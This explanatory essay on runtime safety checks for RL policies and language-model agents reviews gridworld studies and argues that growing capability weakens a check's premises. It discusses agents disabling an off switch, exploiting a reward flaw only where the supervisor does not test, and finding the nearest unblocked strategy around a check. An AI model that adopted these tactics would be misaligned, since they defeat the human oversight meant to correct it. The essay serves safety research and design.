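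An earlier explanation relied on the distinction between *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they follow, and *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy. Virtual Sarsa counts against that explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two small *gridworlds*, in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it has detoured to press a button that disables the off switch. In the second, which models self-damage, a bottle of whisky stands on the shortest path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the system then replaces 90 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, which makes the goal harder to reach.

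| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and drinking environments. Interruption and drunkenness both replace the action the policy chose, and the algorithms don't distinguish between them. Those that leave the off switch alone do so because they ignore such changes, which is also why they don't learn to avoid drinking. Virtual Sarsa was the least stable on the off switch, with some runs alternating between disabling it and leaving it alone late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that experiment.

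A designer who knows which changes the learner should ignore and which it should avoid can train it to do both. The learner would record the executed action after an interruption, and so ignore the interruption, but record the intended action after the whisky, and so learn to avoid drinking. This works only if the change depends on the state and the proposed action, and not on the rest of the policy. The designer must also sort every possible change in advance, which is easy on a grid with one bottle and one switch but probably harder in more complex environments.

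In Langlois and Everitt's third task, an agent could choose to do a job in a simulator or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in the reward function in either place. Before the agent did the real job, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulator and aborted the job if the policy exploited the flaw there. In reality, the agent received a reward of 2 for doing the job properly, 3 for exploiting the flaw, and −3 if the job was aborted. In the simulator, it received 0 for doing the job properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. On 10 percent of attempts, the agent ended up in the place it hadn't chosen.

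Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real job and try to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting the job. Calculated from the rules of the task, the average for this policy is −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulator, where nobody intervened, and averaged 0.6. The evolution strategy needed far more training, but it learned to behave properly in the simulator and exploit the flaw in the real job, which averaged 2.7. Doing the real job without exploiting the flaw would have averaged 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

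Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's policy may be the most desirable of the three, even though it scored lowest, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. The evolution strategy's policy scored highest and gave the supervisor no sign of a problem.

These results don't carry over directly to *policy-gradient* algorithms, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well and which developers commonly use for robots and language models. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the system favoured actions the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46, while the evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE matched neither pattern, dividing its proposals between the two better actions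 and averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to later work.

### Dependence on the check

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest early study of whether policies come to rely on a check in 2022. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, check and training method, and tested each one with the check on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The check enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

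The best-known results come from agents trained using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and a Simplex check that simulated its fallback at each step. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with the check succeeded in 92 percent of tests with it and 34 percent without it. When agents also received a small penalty for each override during training, they succeeded in 73 percent of tests with the check and 46 percent without it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents succeeded about as often without the check as with it, at 92 and 89 percent. On the pendulum, none of the agents trained with the check and on the policy's own actions did worse when the check was turned off.

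The number of overrides explains much of this difference. In 1,000 three-dimensional tests, the check overrode the penalised agents once in total. In two dimensions, it still overrode them about 108 times per test, so switching it off changed much of what the spacecraft did.

However, a fall in success when the check is turned off doesn't prove that training with the check caused the reliance. Hamilton and colleagues also tested agents trained without a check. The table gives success rates in two-dimensional docking under PPO for four check designs, first with the check on and then with it off. The explicit designs use a safe set computed beforehand, and the implicit ones simulate the fallback. The barrier designs make the smallest correction that keeps the spacecraft safe.

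| Check used in the test | Trained without check or penalty | Trained with check | Trained with check and override penalty | Trained without check, speeding penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Implicit Simplex | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Explicit barrier | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
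| Implicit barrier | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.76 |

With the implicit Simplex check, agents that had never trained with it fell from 73 to 27 percent, nearly as far as agents that had trained with it. Neither group had any reason to learn the speed limit, since breaking it was not penalized in training. The explicit barrier is better evidence that the check itself does harm. Agents trained with it ended up at 23 percent without it, below the 37 percent of agents trained with neither check nor penalty.

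Even that gap may be due to chance. The agents in the first column had the same kind of training in every row, yet their success without a check ranged from 20 to 47 percent. Ten seeds per group are enough to show that large falls happen, but not to rank the designs reliably.

Success also meant only that the spacecraft docked. The agents trained with the explicit Simplex check and no penalty seem independent of it, because their success rates with and without it barely differ (85 and 83 percent). But without the check, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke them about once per run. Tests for dependence should therefore count violations as well as completed tasks.

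Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a check always carries a risk of dependence, and that penalizing overrides makes dependence less likely. When tested without a check, the best agents were usually those that had trained without one and been penalized for speeding. The speeding penalty was at least 0.1 per step, compared with 0.001 for an override, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a check. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. The drone policy described earlier also trained with a penalty on corrections but did badly without its filter, so a penalty doesn't always prevent dependence.

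### When different proposals have the same result

Action aliasing can also make a policy rely on a check. As described earlier, projection turns all the car's proposals above −0.91 m/s² into the same action. If the best action is −2 m/s² and the policy proposes +2, the proposal needs to change a lot, but a small change to +1.9 doesn't affect the result, so the learner can't tell which way to adjust it.

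When a policy sets several controls at once, an override removes only part of the learning signal. With two controls, an action is a point in a plane and the safe actions form a region of that plane. Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest point on the region's edge. The learner can still detect the effect of shifting its proposed action parallel to the edge, but not of moving it straight towards the edge, because the executed action stays the same until the proposal is inside the region.

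Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. The first treats the filter as part of the *environment*, so the learner receives only its own proposed actions and their results. The second makes the filter the last layer of the *policy*, so the learner evaluates the corrected action and differentiates through the correction to find each parameter's effect.

The difference matters for algorithms whose policy outputs a single action and improves it by following the slope of Q. When the filter is in the environment, Q is a function of the proposal u, and its true slope is zero everywhere above −0.91. When the filter is in the policy, Q is a function of the executed action, and the slope is a product:

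dQ/du = (dQ/d(executed action)) × (d(executed action)/du)

The second factor is exactly zero above −0.91, no matter how good the estimate of Q is. But in the environment version, a neural network only approximates Q, and its errors may help by leaving a slight slope for the policy to follow.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same best achievable return. They also prove that the updates are identical for algorithms in which the policy outputs probabilities and the learner estimates only the values of states. In practice, then, the choice between the versions matters mainly for policies that output a single action.

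The experiments compared placing the filter in the environment with placing it inside the policy. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each setting. For single-action policies, the two placements performed about equally on the pendulum, and placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

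Adding a term that depends on the size of the correction removed most of this disadvantage. With the better of two such terms, a filter inside the policy did at least as well as a filter in the environment with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Markgraf and colleagues tried four strengths for each term and compared the best result of each, so a designer who has to guess the strength may do worse.

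### Which action to record

Recording the executed action suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions that its own policy didn't choose, but it can severely impair an on-policy algorithm. When Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO on the executed action instead of the proposed one, its agents docked in at most 3 percent of tests with the safety check on and in none with it off. On the pendulum, their return fell from 851 with the check on to 307 with it off. Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm also trained on executed actions, scored about 985 on the pendulum with the check on or off.

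Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept PPO from exploring. Another, mathematical reason is that a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probability of the recorded action as if the policy had chosen it. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof that, even if the filter is part of the policy, the correct update uses the probability of the proposed action.

A designer can also keep two records of each override, one of the executed action and its real result, and one of the rejected action and an estimate of what it would have caused. The policy can then learn from crashes that the override prevented. Hamilton and colleagues describe this method but didn't test it. It requires an off-policy algorithm and a model good enough to predict the crash. A safety check that simulates its fallback already has such a model.

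For a language-model agent, the harness normally leaves the blocked tool call in the transcript, followed by the error message. If developers train on these transcripts with a policy-gradient method, the record contains the proposed action, and the check is part of the environment. The van example suggests that the model would learn to expect blocks and work around them, which could be helpful or harmful. If developers edit the transcripts to replace the blocked call with the permitted one, the record contains the executed action instead, and the experiments with PPO are a reason for caution.

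### Whether to penalise overrides

The usual remedy for action aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each override. A common choice is the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w. With w = 1, the car loses 8.5 for proposing +2 and 0.8 for proposing 0, so the penalty reflects that 0 was closer to being safe. A fixed penalty per override would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones, but not +2 from 0. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones, and note that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found the same with their drone.

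For policies that output probabilities, the penalty greatly improved returns on the pendulum and the quadrotor. It helped slightly with energy management and slightly reduced returns on the obstacle course, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. A large penalty weight also hurt single-action policies on the pendulum. The penalty changes the goal of training, so a policy may give up some reward to avoid harmless corrections. If the check is over-cautious, the policy is also penalized when safe actions are blocked, and learns to avoid them.

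A penalty works as intended only if the learner records the proposed action. Suppose the car's policy proposes +2, the check executes −0.91 instead, and the learner stores −0.91 with a penalty of 8.5. The learner then attributes the penalty to the safe action and values that action less the next time.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the policy learns to avoid both overrides and the states that lead to them. For the car, this means slowing down earlier. But the penalty counts overrides, and an agent can reduce those either by breaking fewer rules or by breaking them where the check doesn't detect it. In the gridworld with the off switch, disabling the switch would reduce overrides to zero. The agent can't evade the check this way if nothing it does can affect the check or its inputs. Where that is uncertain, penalizing violations that the designer measures separately is safer than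 penalizing overrides.

### Whether the check will stay

A policy's dependence on a safety filter does no harm while the filter works, so a designer who intends to keep the filter can let the policy rely on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and deployment for this reason. Its policies experience the consequences of each override and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that rarely trigger it. Zhang and colleagues also deploy the policy and filter together, and they add no safety term to the reward because an override that spoils the task already reduces the policy's return.

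As a policy learns to avoid danger, a filter trained alongside it encounters fewer dangerous states and may become worse at handling them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their filter on stored experience that includes unsafe moments from early in training, while the policy learns only from recent runs.

Other designers use a safety filter only during training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to walk without a runtime filter, because its onboard computer has limited time for extra computation and its sensors are noisy. They filtered the robot's actions in simulation with a control barrier function, and added a reward term that steers the policy away from actions that trigger the filter. They argue that filtering alone may not teach the policy the rule, while a reward term alone doesn't prevent unsafe actions during training and is sensitive to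 its weight. The resulting policies climbed stairs and avoided obstacles on a real Unitree G1 robot with no filter running, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail.

That is evidence that a policy can learn a rule from the check that overrides it, at least for obstacles and stairs like those in training. Running the policy without the check, however, gives up the check's guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the simulated system close to the safe set if the time steps are short, but the proof doesn't cover the robot on the stairs, which ran without the filter. That robot's safety depends on the policy's parameters θ, as it would with any other training constraint.

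The runtime check may crash, so even a designer who plans to keep it has reason to test the policy without it, in simulation or another setting where a failure does no damage.

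## Whether checks stay reliable as the policy becomes more capable

The safety proofs for runtime checks do not depend on how capable the policy is. The Simplex switch, the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues, and the ideal check on tool calls that Ray describes all enforce their rules whatever the policy proposes.

Software that rejects illegal chess moves works as well on the strongest chess engine as on a beginner. The engine wins more games, but it still can't move a rook diagonally. Checks on robots and software agents differ from this one, and some of the differences matter more as the policy improves.

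### An argument in five premises

The argument that capability doesn't matter needs five premises:

1. Every consequential action passes through the check.
2. The check's facts and predictions are right.
3. The rule covers the harm that matters.
4. A safe substitute always exists.
5. The policy cannot influence the check or its inputs.

Suppose all five are true and the system is in its safe set. The policy proposes an action *u*. If *u* could have any consequences, it goes to the check, which correctly predicts the next state and applies a rule that covers the harm. If the next state is in the safe set, *u* goes ahead. Otherwise, the check executes a substitute that keeps the system in the set. The next state is safe either way, and since the policy can't alter the check, the same reasoning applies at every later step:

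for every s in the safe set and every u, the state after check(s, u) is in the safe set

The policy affects this only by choosing *u*, and the statement covers every choice, including any that a more capable policy would make.

The chess software satisfies all five premises. Players can change the board only by submitting moves, the program's record of the position is exact, and the rules fully specify which moves are illegal. A player whose move is illegal can make a legal one instead, unless the game is already over, and no move can alter the program.

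The premise about influence matters even though a check whose facts are always right can't have been misled. Engineers usually confirm the other premises before deployment, and they need this one to keep the others true afterwards.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Capability doesn't appear in the argument, but it can make a premise false.

### Actions the check doesn't see, and facts it gets wrong

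Suppose a check tests every arm movement of a factory robot for collisions. While the robot can only stack boxes, this covers everything it does. A more capable policy might also operate other machines, for example by pressing the button that starts a saw. The check would allow that movement because the finger's path is clear, even though the saw could injure someone. Engineers can give the saw its own check or put its controls out of the robot's reach. Both are easy once someone has listed what the robot can affect, but the list gets longer as the policy improves.

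A language-model agent's harness inspects its tool calls, but its answers often reach the user unchecked. If people follow a capable model's advice without examining it, that advice can have the same effect as a tool call. Developers can check answers too, but usually only with a judge that makes mistakes.

Programs that the agent runs are easier to enclose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) that limit what the model may do. Virtual machines separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Reports in 2026 described agents acting outside their limits, and OpenAI now warns against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

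A check can also fail more often under a more capable policy, even if the check's model stays the same, because the policy may leave less margin for the model's errors. Suppose the car's check assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s², but worn tyres allow only 4.5. A cautious policy that always keeps 3 m more than the check requires will stop from 10 m/s with 1.9 m to spare. A faster policy that has learned to use all the room the check allows will start braking 10 m from the wall and hit it at about 3 m/s.

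As with the wet road, a check that assumed the worst braking would have protected both policies but caused more false blocks. Engineers can also forbid speeds and manoeuvres they haven't tested, so the check never has to predict them.

In software, it is often unclear what a tool does. Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on eight harmless tools and eight harmful variants with the same descriptions. The rules classified 88 percent of the tools correctly based on the descriptions, records of each tool's requests to the operating system, and its observed effects. Source code exposed more risks but also led the rules to reject more harmless tools that had powerful functions. A more capable agent is likely to use more tools, including programs it wrote minutes earlier, so people have less time to examine each one.

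The developer can restrict the agent to tools that someone has examined, and can base the most important rules on trusted records such as a ledger, whose total is correct however capable the agent is. A judge that reads text is more vulnerable. Ray shows that if someone can reword what the judge reads, even within fixed bounds, the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on ordinary text no longer holds. The designer has to allow a margin for the rewording, which again means more false blocks.

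### Harm that the rule leaves out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that specifications for open-ended tasks are hard to write without leaving a substantial gap between what people specified and what they intended. For a runtime check, this gap consists of the harmful actions that its rule permits, which can go ahead even if the check catches every violation of the rule.

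A more capable policy can widen the gap between what a rule forbids and the harm it is meant to prevent, because the policy can take actions that nobody considered when writing the rule. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot must keep its arm at least 1 m from any person. While the robot can only carry parcels, this rule prevents it from hitting anyone. If a later policy learns to toss parcels into bins because that is faster, it can hit someone 3 m away with a parcel without breaking the rule.

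The engineers can restate the rule so that nothing the robot moves may come within 1 m of a person. This covers tossing, pushing, dropping and methods nobody has thought of yet. But the check then has to make harder predictions, because it must predict where parcels will land.

The transfer limit has a similar gap. It is meant to protect the owner's savings, but it only limits transfers to each recipient, to 500 a day. An agent that pays two suppliers can send at most 1,000 a day, while an agent capable enough to run all the purchasing might pay 40 suppliers and could send 20,000. Adding a limit on the daily total would fix this exactly, and applying it would require no judgement. The agent could still spend 400 on goods the owner doesn't need, because the ledger doesn't show whether a purchase is a good one.

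### Substitutes, and influence over the check

A slow cart can stop almost anywhere, so its check always has a safe action to substitute for the policy's. A more capable policy might make a legged robot run, and a running robot that freezes falls over. A well-designed check would therefore not let the robot run until engineers had built a fallback that could slow it down safely. The check would still have a safe substitute, but it would prevent the robot from using some of its new ability.

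When a check overrides a software agent, the usual fallback is to do nothing. An agent that drafts replies to customers can stop with little harm. But if a hospital lets a more capable agent schedule its operating theatres, stopping halfway through the day could delay urgent surgery. The hospital can keep its old booking procedure and trained staff ready, as the cooling plants kept their hand-written program, but this becomes harder if the agent reorganises the schedule so much that the old procedure no longer fits.

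A policy can also affect the check's inputs as a side effect. Suppose a car learns to save fuel by driving close behind lorries, where there is less air resistance. The lorries block its camera's view of the road ahead, so the check has less information. As with the robot in the unmapped building, the check can treat unseen space as unsafe, which forces the car to drop back.

Ravindran and Deochake assume that external tools cannot tamper with the enforcement code, and they exclude attacks on the operating system and the model. For an agent that writes software, developers have to make the first assumption true, because the agent may have permission to edit the code base that contains the check. They can keep the check and its records on a separate system that the agent's account cannot access. This protects the check whatever the agent's goals are, as long as the separation has no security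 flaws, which a more capable agent may be better at finding.

If the check refers doubtful calls to a person, that reviewer can be swayed by the agent's explanation, and an agent that writes better has more influence on the decision. The harness can show the reviewer the database records instead of the explanation. This helps less when the reviewer needs to be told what the action is for in order to understand it.

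None of this requires an unusually capable policy. The agents described earlier that learned to disable an off switch were moving around a small grid.

### How search multiplies misses

Suppose a check misses 1 percent of harmful plans, and each miss is independent of the others. If the policy submits *n* harmful plans, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Harmful plans submitted | At least one passes, miss rate 1% | At least one passes, miss rate 0.1% | At least one passes, no misses |
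|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 0 |

A policy may get past a check without intending harm, by trying another route to its goal each time the check blocks one. A more capable policy can find more routes, so a miss rate that was acceptable when the policy could find three may be unacceptable when it can find 500.

Repeated attempts don't defeat a check that catches every violation of its rule. If the agent tries 500 times to send 600 to one recipient, the ledger rule refuses every attempt for the same reason. Search can still find harmful actions that the rule doesn't prohibit.

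A designer can also limit how many plans the policy may try. If the harness ends the task after three blocked plans, the probability that a harmful one gets through is about 3 percent, however many more the policy could have produced. The risk still accumulates across tasks. If 100 tasks each lead to three harmful plans, the probability that at least one passes is 95 percent.

Assuming that the check misses each plan independently can overstate or understate the risk that a harmful plan passes. If harmful plans come in 100 equally common kinds, and the check always catches 99 of them and always misses the other, its overall miss rate is 1 percent. If the policy picks one kind at random and submits 500 versions of it, the probability that any pass is only 1 percent, because the check treats all the versions alike. But if the policy submits one plan of each kind, one is certain to pass, compared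 with a 63 percent chance under independence. Variety matters more than the number of attempts, and a more capable policy is likely to produce more varied plans.

Counting submissions also relies on the policy learning about the check only by submitting plans. A policy that could predict the check's decisions could search internally for a plan that passes and submit only that one, so a limit on blocked attempts would give no protection.

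If a second check also missed 1 percent of plans, independently of the first, the probability that at least one of 500 plans gets through would fall from 99.3 percent to about 5 percent. The benefit shrinks if both checks miss the same plans, as it does when training is combined with a runtime check.

Testing gives only a rough idea of how widely users will search for ways around a safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The example concerns a whole product rather than a single runtime check, but it suggests that a large group of users searches much more widely than a team of testers.

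### Nearest unblocked strategy

The calculation treats harmful plans as random draws. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that when people forbid a strong optimiser's plan, its next plan is often the most similar one still allowed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from the plan's score for using heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug they can list, and it starts research on a new one. After several more patches it seems well behaved, until it becomes capable enough to consider altering people's brains directly.

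Arbital lists three conditions for this pattern. The AI must be searching for ways to meet some criterion, which a plan similar to the forbidden one may also meet. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. And people must lack a complete definition of what they value, because otherwise they could give the AI that definition instead of a series of patches. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can confirm that no other square works like the centre. Companies often follow the same pattern when a law bans a profitable practice, adopting a similar one that barely complies.

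Arbital's argument is about penalties added to the AI's goal, which are closer to training constraints than to overrides. A runtime block is firmer, because an agent might accept a penalty of 100 points for a gain of 200, but the check blocks the action however large the gain. But blocking an action doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent has just as much reason to look for a close substitute that the check allows.

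Suppose an agent has to reduce the electricity bill of a warehouse full of frozen food, and ranks its plans by how much they save:

| Plan | Saving per day | Does the food stay at or below −18°C? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the freezers off | 100 | no |
| Set the freezers to −5°C | 70 | no |
| Cut the power for six hours each night | 40 | no |
| Repair the door seals | 15 | yes |

A rule against switching the freezers off leads the agent to set them to −5°C instead. A second rule, against changing the setting, leads it to cut the power at night. A less capable agent that had thought only of switching the freezers off or repairing their seals would have started on the seals after the first rule, so tests on that agent would have suggested that one rule was enough.

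A rule that the food must stay at or below −18°C blocks all three harmful plans. It works because the designers could name the outcome they cared about and a check can predict temperatures. Arbital's more general remedy is to give the AI a list of permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones. A runtime check can enforce this by blocking anything that isn't on the list. This blocks unforeseen harmful plans, but it also blocks unforeseen good ones, and new plans are much of the reason for wanting a more capable agent.

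One commenter on the Arbital page largely agreed with the argument but doubted that the problem would arise in practice. The commenter thought that sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximises an explicit goal with a few exclusions added, because it is so obviously unworkable. Someone replied that the disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

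Language-model agents don't fit either position neatly. Developers train them to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way, but don't give them an explicit goal with a list of penalties. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, small models seldom completed the task safely after a judge rejected their proposals. A more capable model would probably recover more often. Its ability to find another way makes it useful after a correct block, but also leads it to the nearest unblocked plan when the rule has a gap.

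### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, a programme to make the premises about prediction and harm true by design, even for systems more intelligent than people. It has three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The car's check is a small example, with the equations of motion as the world model, "never hit the wall" as the specification, and the braking calculation as the verifier.

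The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A weaker form is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. In every case, the world model should include all the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide how much risk the specification allows.

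They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without needing its test driver, but that record no longer predicts its safety if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They use bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4 percent a decade.

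The main objection is that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so even perfect verification would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

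Dalrymple and colleagues hope for guarantees about machines that make DNA, but biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body's starting state, which are hard to get. A multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

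Several comments on Dickson's post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, weaken this objection. One says the proposal was only to prove that a machine cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. That is fair, but the narrower rule leaves a gap like the one described above, because it doesn't cover harmful sequences that nobody has listed. Another comment, from a supporter of verification, says that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify any system, and that physicists already know the basic laws governing everyday matter. But knowing the laws doesn't supply the missing measurements.

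Dickson also describes the programme's supporters as mostly seeking guarantees of zero failures, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is broader and accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. A conservative limit on physical behaviour can also be much simpler than an accurate simulation. The car's check needs a figure for the weakest braking the tyres might provide, not a simulation of the rubber. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can sometimes detect the difference and switch the system to a safe mode in time.

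Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the three components only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people worked out directly which threats concern them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, calls Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques the two most substantive.

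Both sides can be right about different rules. For the car, the freezers and the ledger, engineers can state a conservative model in a few lines, and moving the problem to that model makes the problem much easier to inspect. Dickson's example of misinformation is at the other extreme, because a chatbot's developers can't know whether someone will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A conservative model would have to allow for every possible reader, and a check based on it would block almost everything.

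### How capability can help

A more capable policy may propose fewer actions that need overriding. For example, if it predicts its stopping distance well, it brakes before the check has to. But the evidence so far is mixed, and better performance on the task doesn't ensure fewer overrides. The airline gates still improved GPT-5.2's results, so this stronger model was still proposing changes worth blocking. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authorised scope.

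A lower violation rate can still mean more violations if the agent does more work. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and 1 percent of them break a rule. Its successor makes 20,000 calls a day and 0.1 percent of them break a rule. The check now has to stop 20 violations a day instead of two.

Capable models can also improve the checks. They already draft rules from policy documents, and Ray lists other systems in which language models write code for a check or write code along with a proof of its properties. As with Sha's sorting program, people don't need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small, well-tested program can confirm each step.

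A valid proof shows only that the code does what its specification requires. Models can also help with the specification by searching for harmful cases that a draft rule allows. In the freezer example, a capable model asked to find such cases might have found the −5°C setting before anyone deployed the agent. People would still have to decide which cases are harmful. The model that writes the rule should not be the one that later acts under it, because it could miss the same problems in both roles.

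*Managing frontier AI risk* reports that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously test the company's containment barriers, so the tests become more demanding as the models improve.

Whether this is enough depends on whether the check or the policy improves faster. If a better model reduces the check's miss rate from 1 to 0.1 percent, but the policy can now try 1,000 independent plans instead of 100, the probability that at least one gets past the check is still 63 percent. If the new model has proved that a rule has no misses, the policy's progress makes no difference. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough with the hardest part, modelling the world, before it becomes dangerous.

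### What OpenAI wants a safety case to cover

Because each premise can fail, developers need a way to argue that a whole system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

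The guidelines have three technical parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises as alignment training, containment and monitoring. They correspond roughly to the methods compared so far:

- *Alignment training* is a training constraint. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are in a test.
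- *Containment* supports the premise that every consequential action passes through a check. Developers should search for gaps in the sandboxes and in every service that the model could reach. They should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring* should catch nearly all misaligned actions, which means a low miss rate, and should be able to pause a run before it causes harm.

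A monitor that raises an alarm after an action is weaker than a check that inspects the action before it happens. OpenAI wants to partly compensate for this with automatic pauses. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Another staff member must also look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs.

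The guidelines covered only reinforcement-learning runs. In its November account, OpenAI extended the use of several layers to deployment. It put more weight on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access.

OpenAI's statements suggest that capability affects reliability, at least for checks that depend on judgement. The company has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. It therefore proposes that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set level of capability, and that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman,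 also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

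The company that made these statements has a commercial interest in common standards, which would make its competitors bear the cost of precautions too. But the statements are more credible because the company admits in them a weakness in its own safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the September guidelines but argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The search calculation supports this. If a check misses 1 percent of harmful plans, and the misses are independent, it blocks 99 on average before it lets one through, so a developer who investigates blocked plans will usually have many warnings before the first failure.
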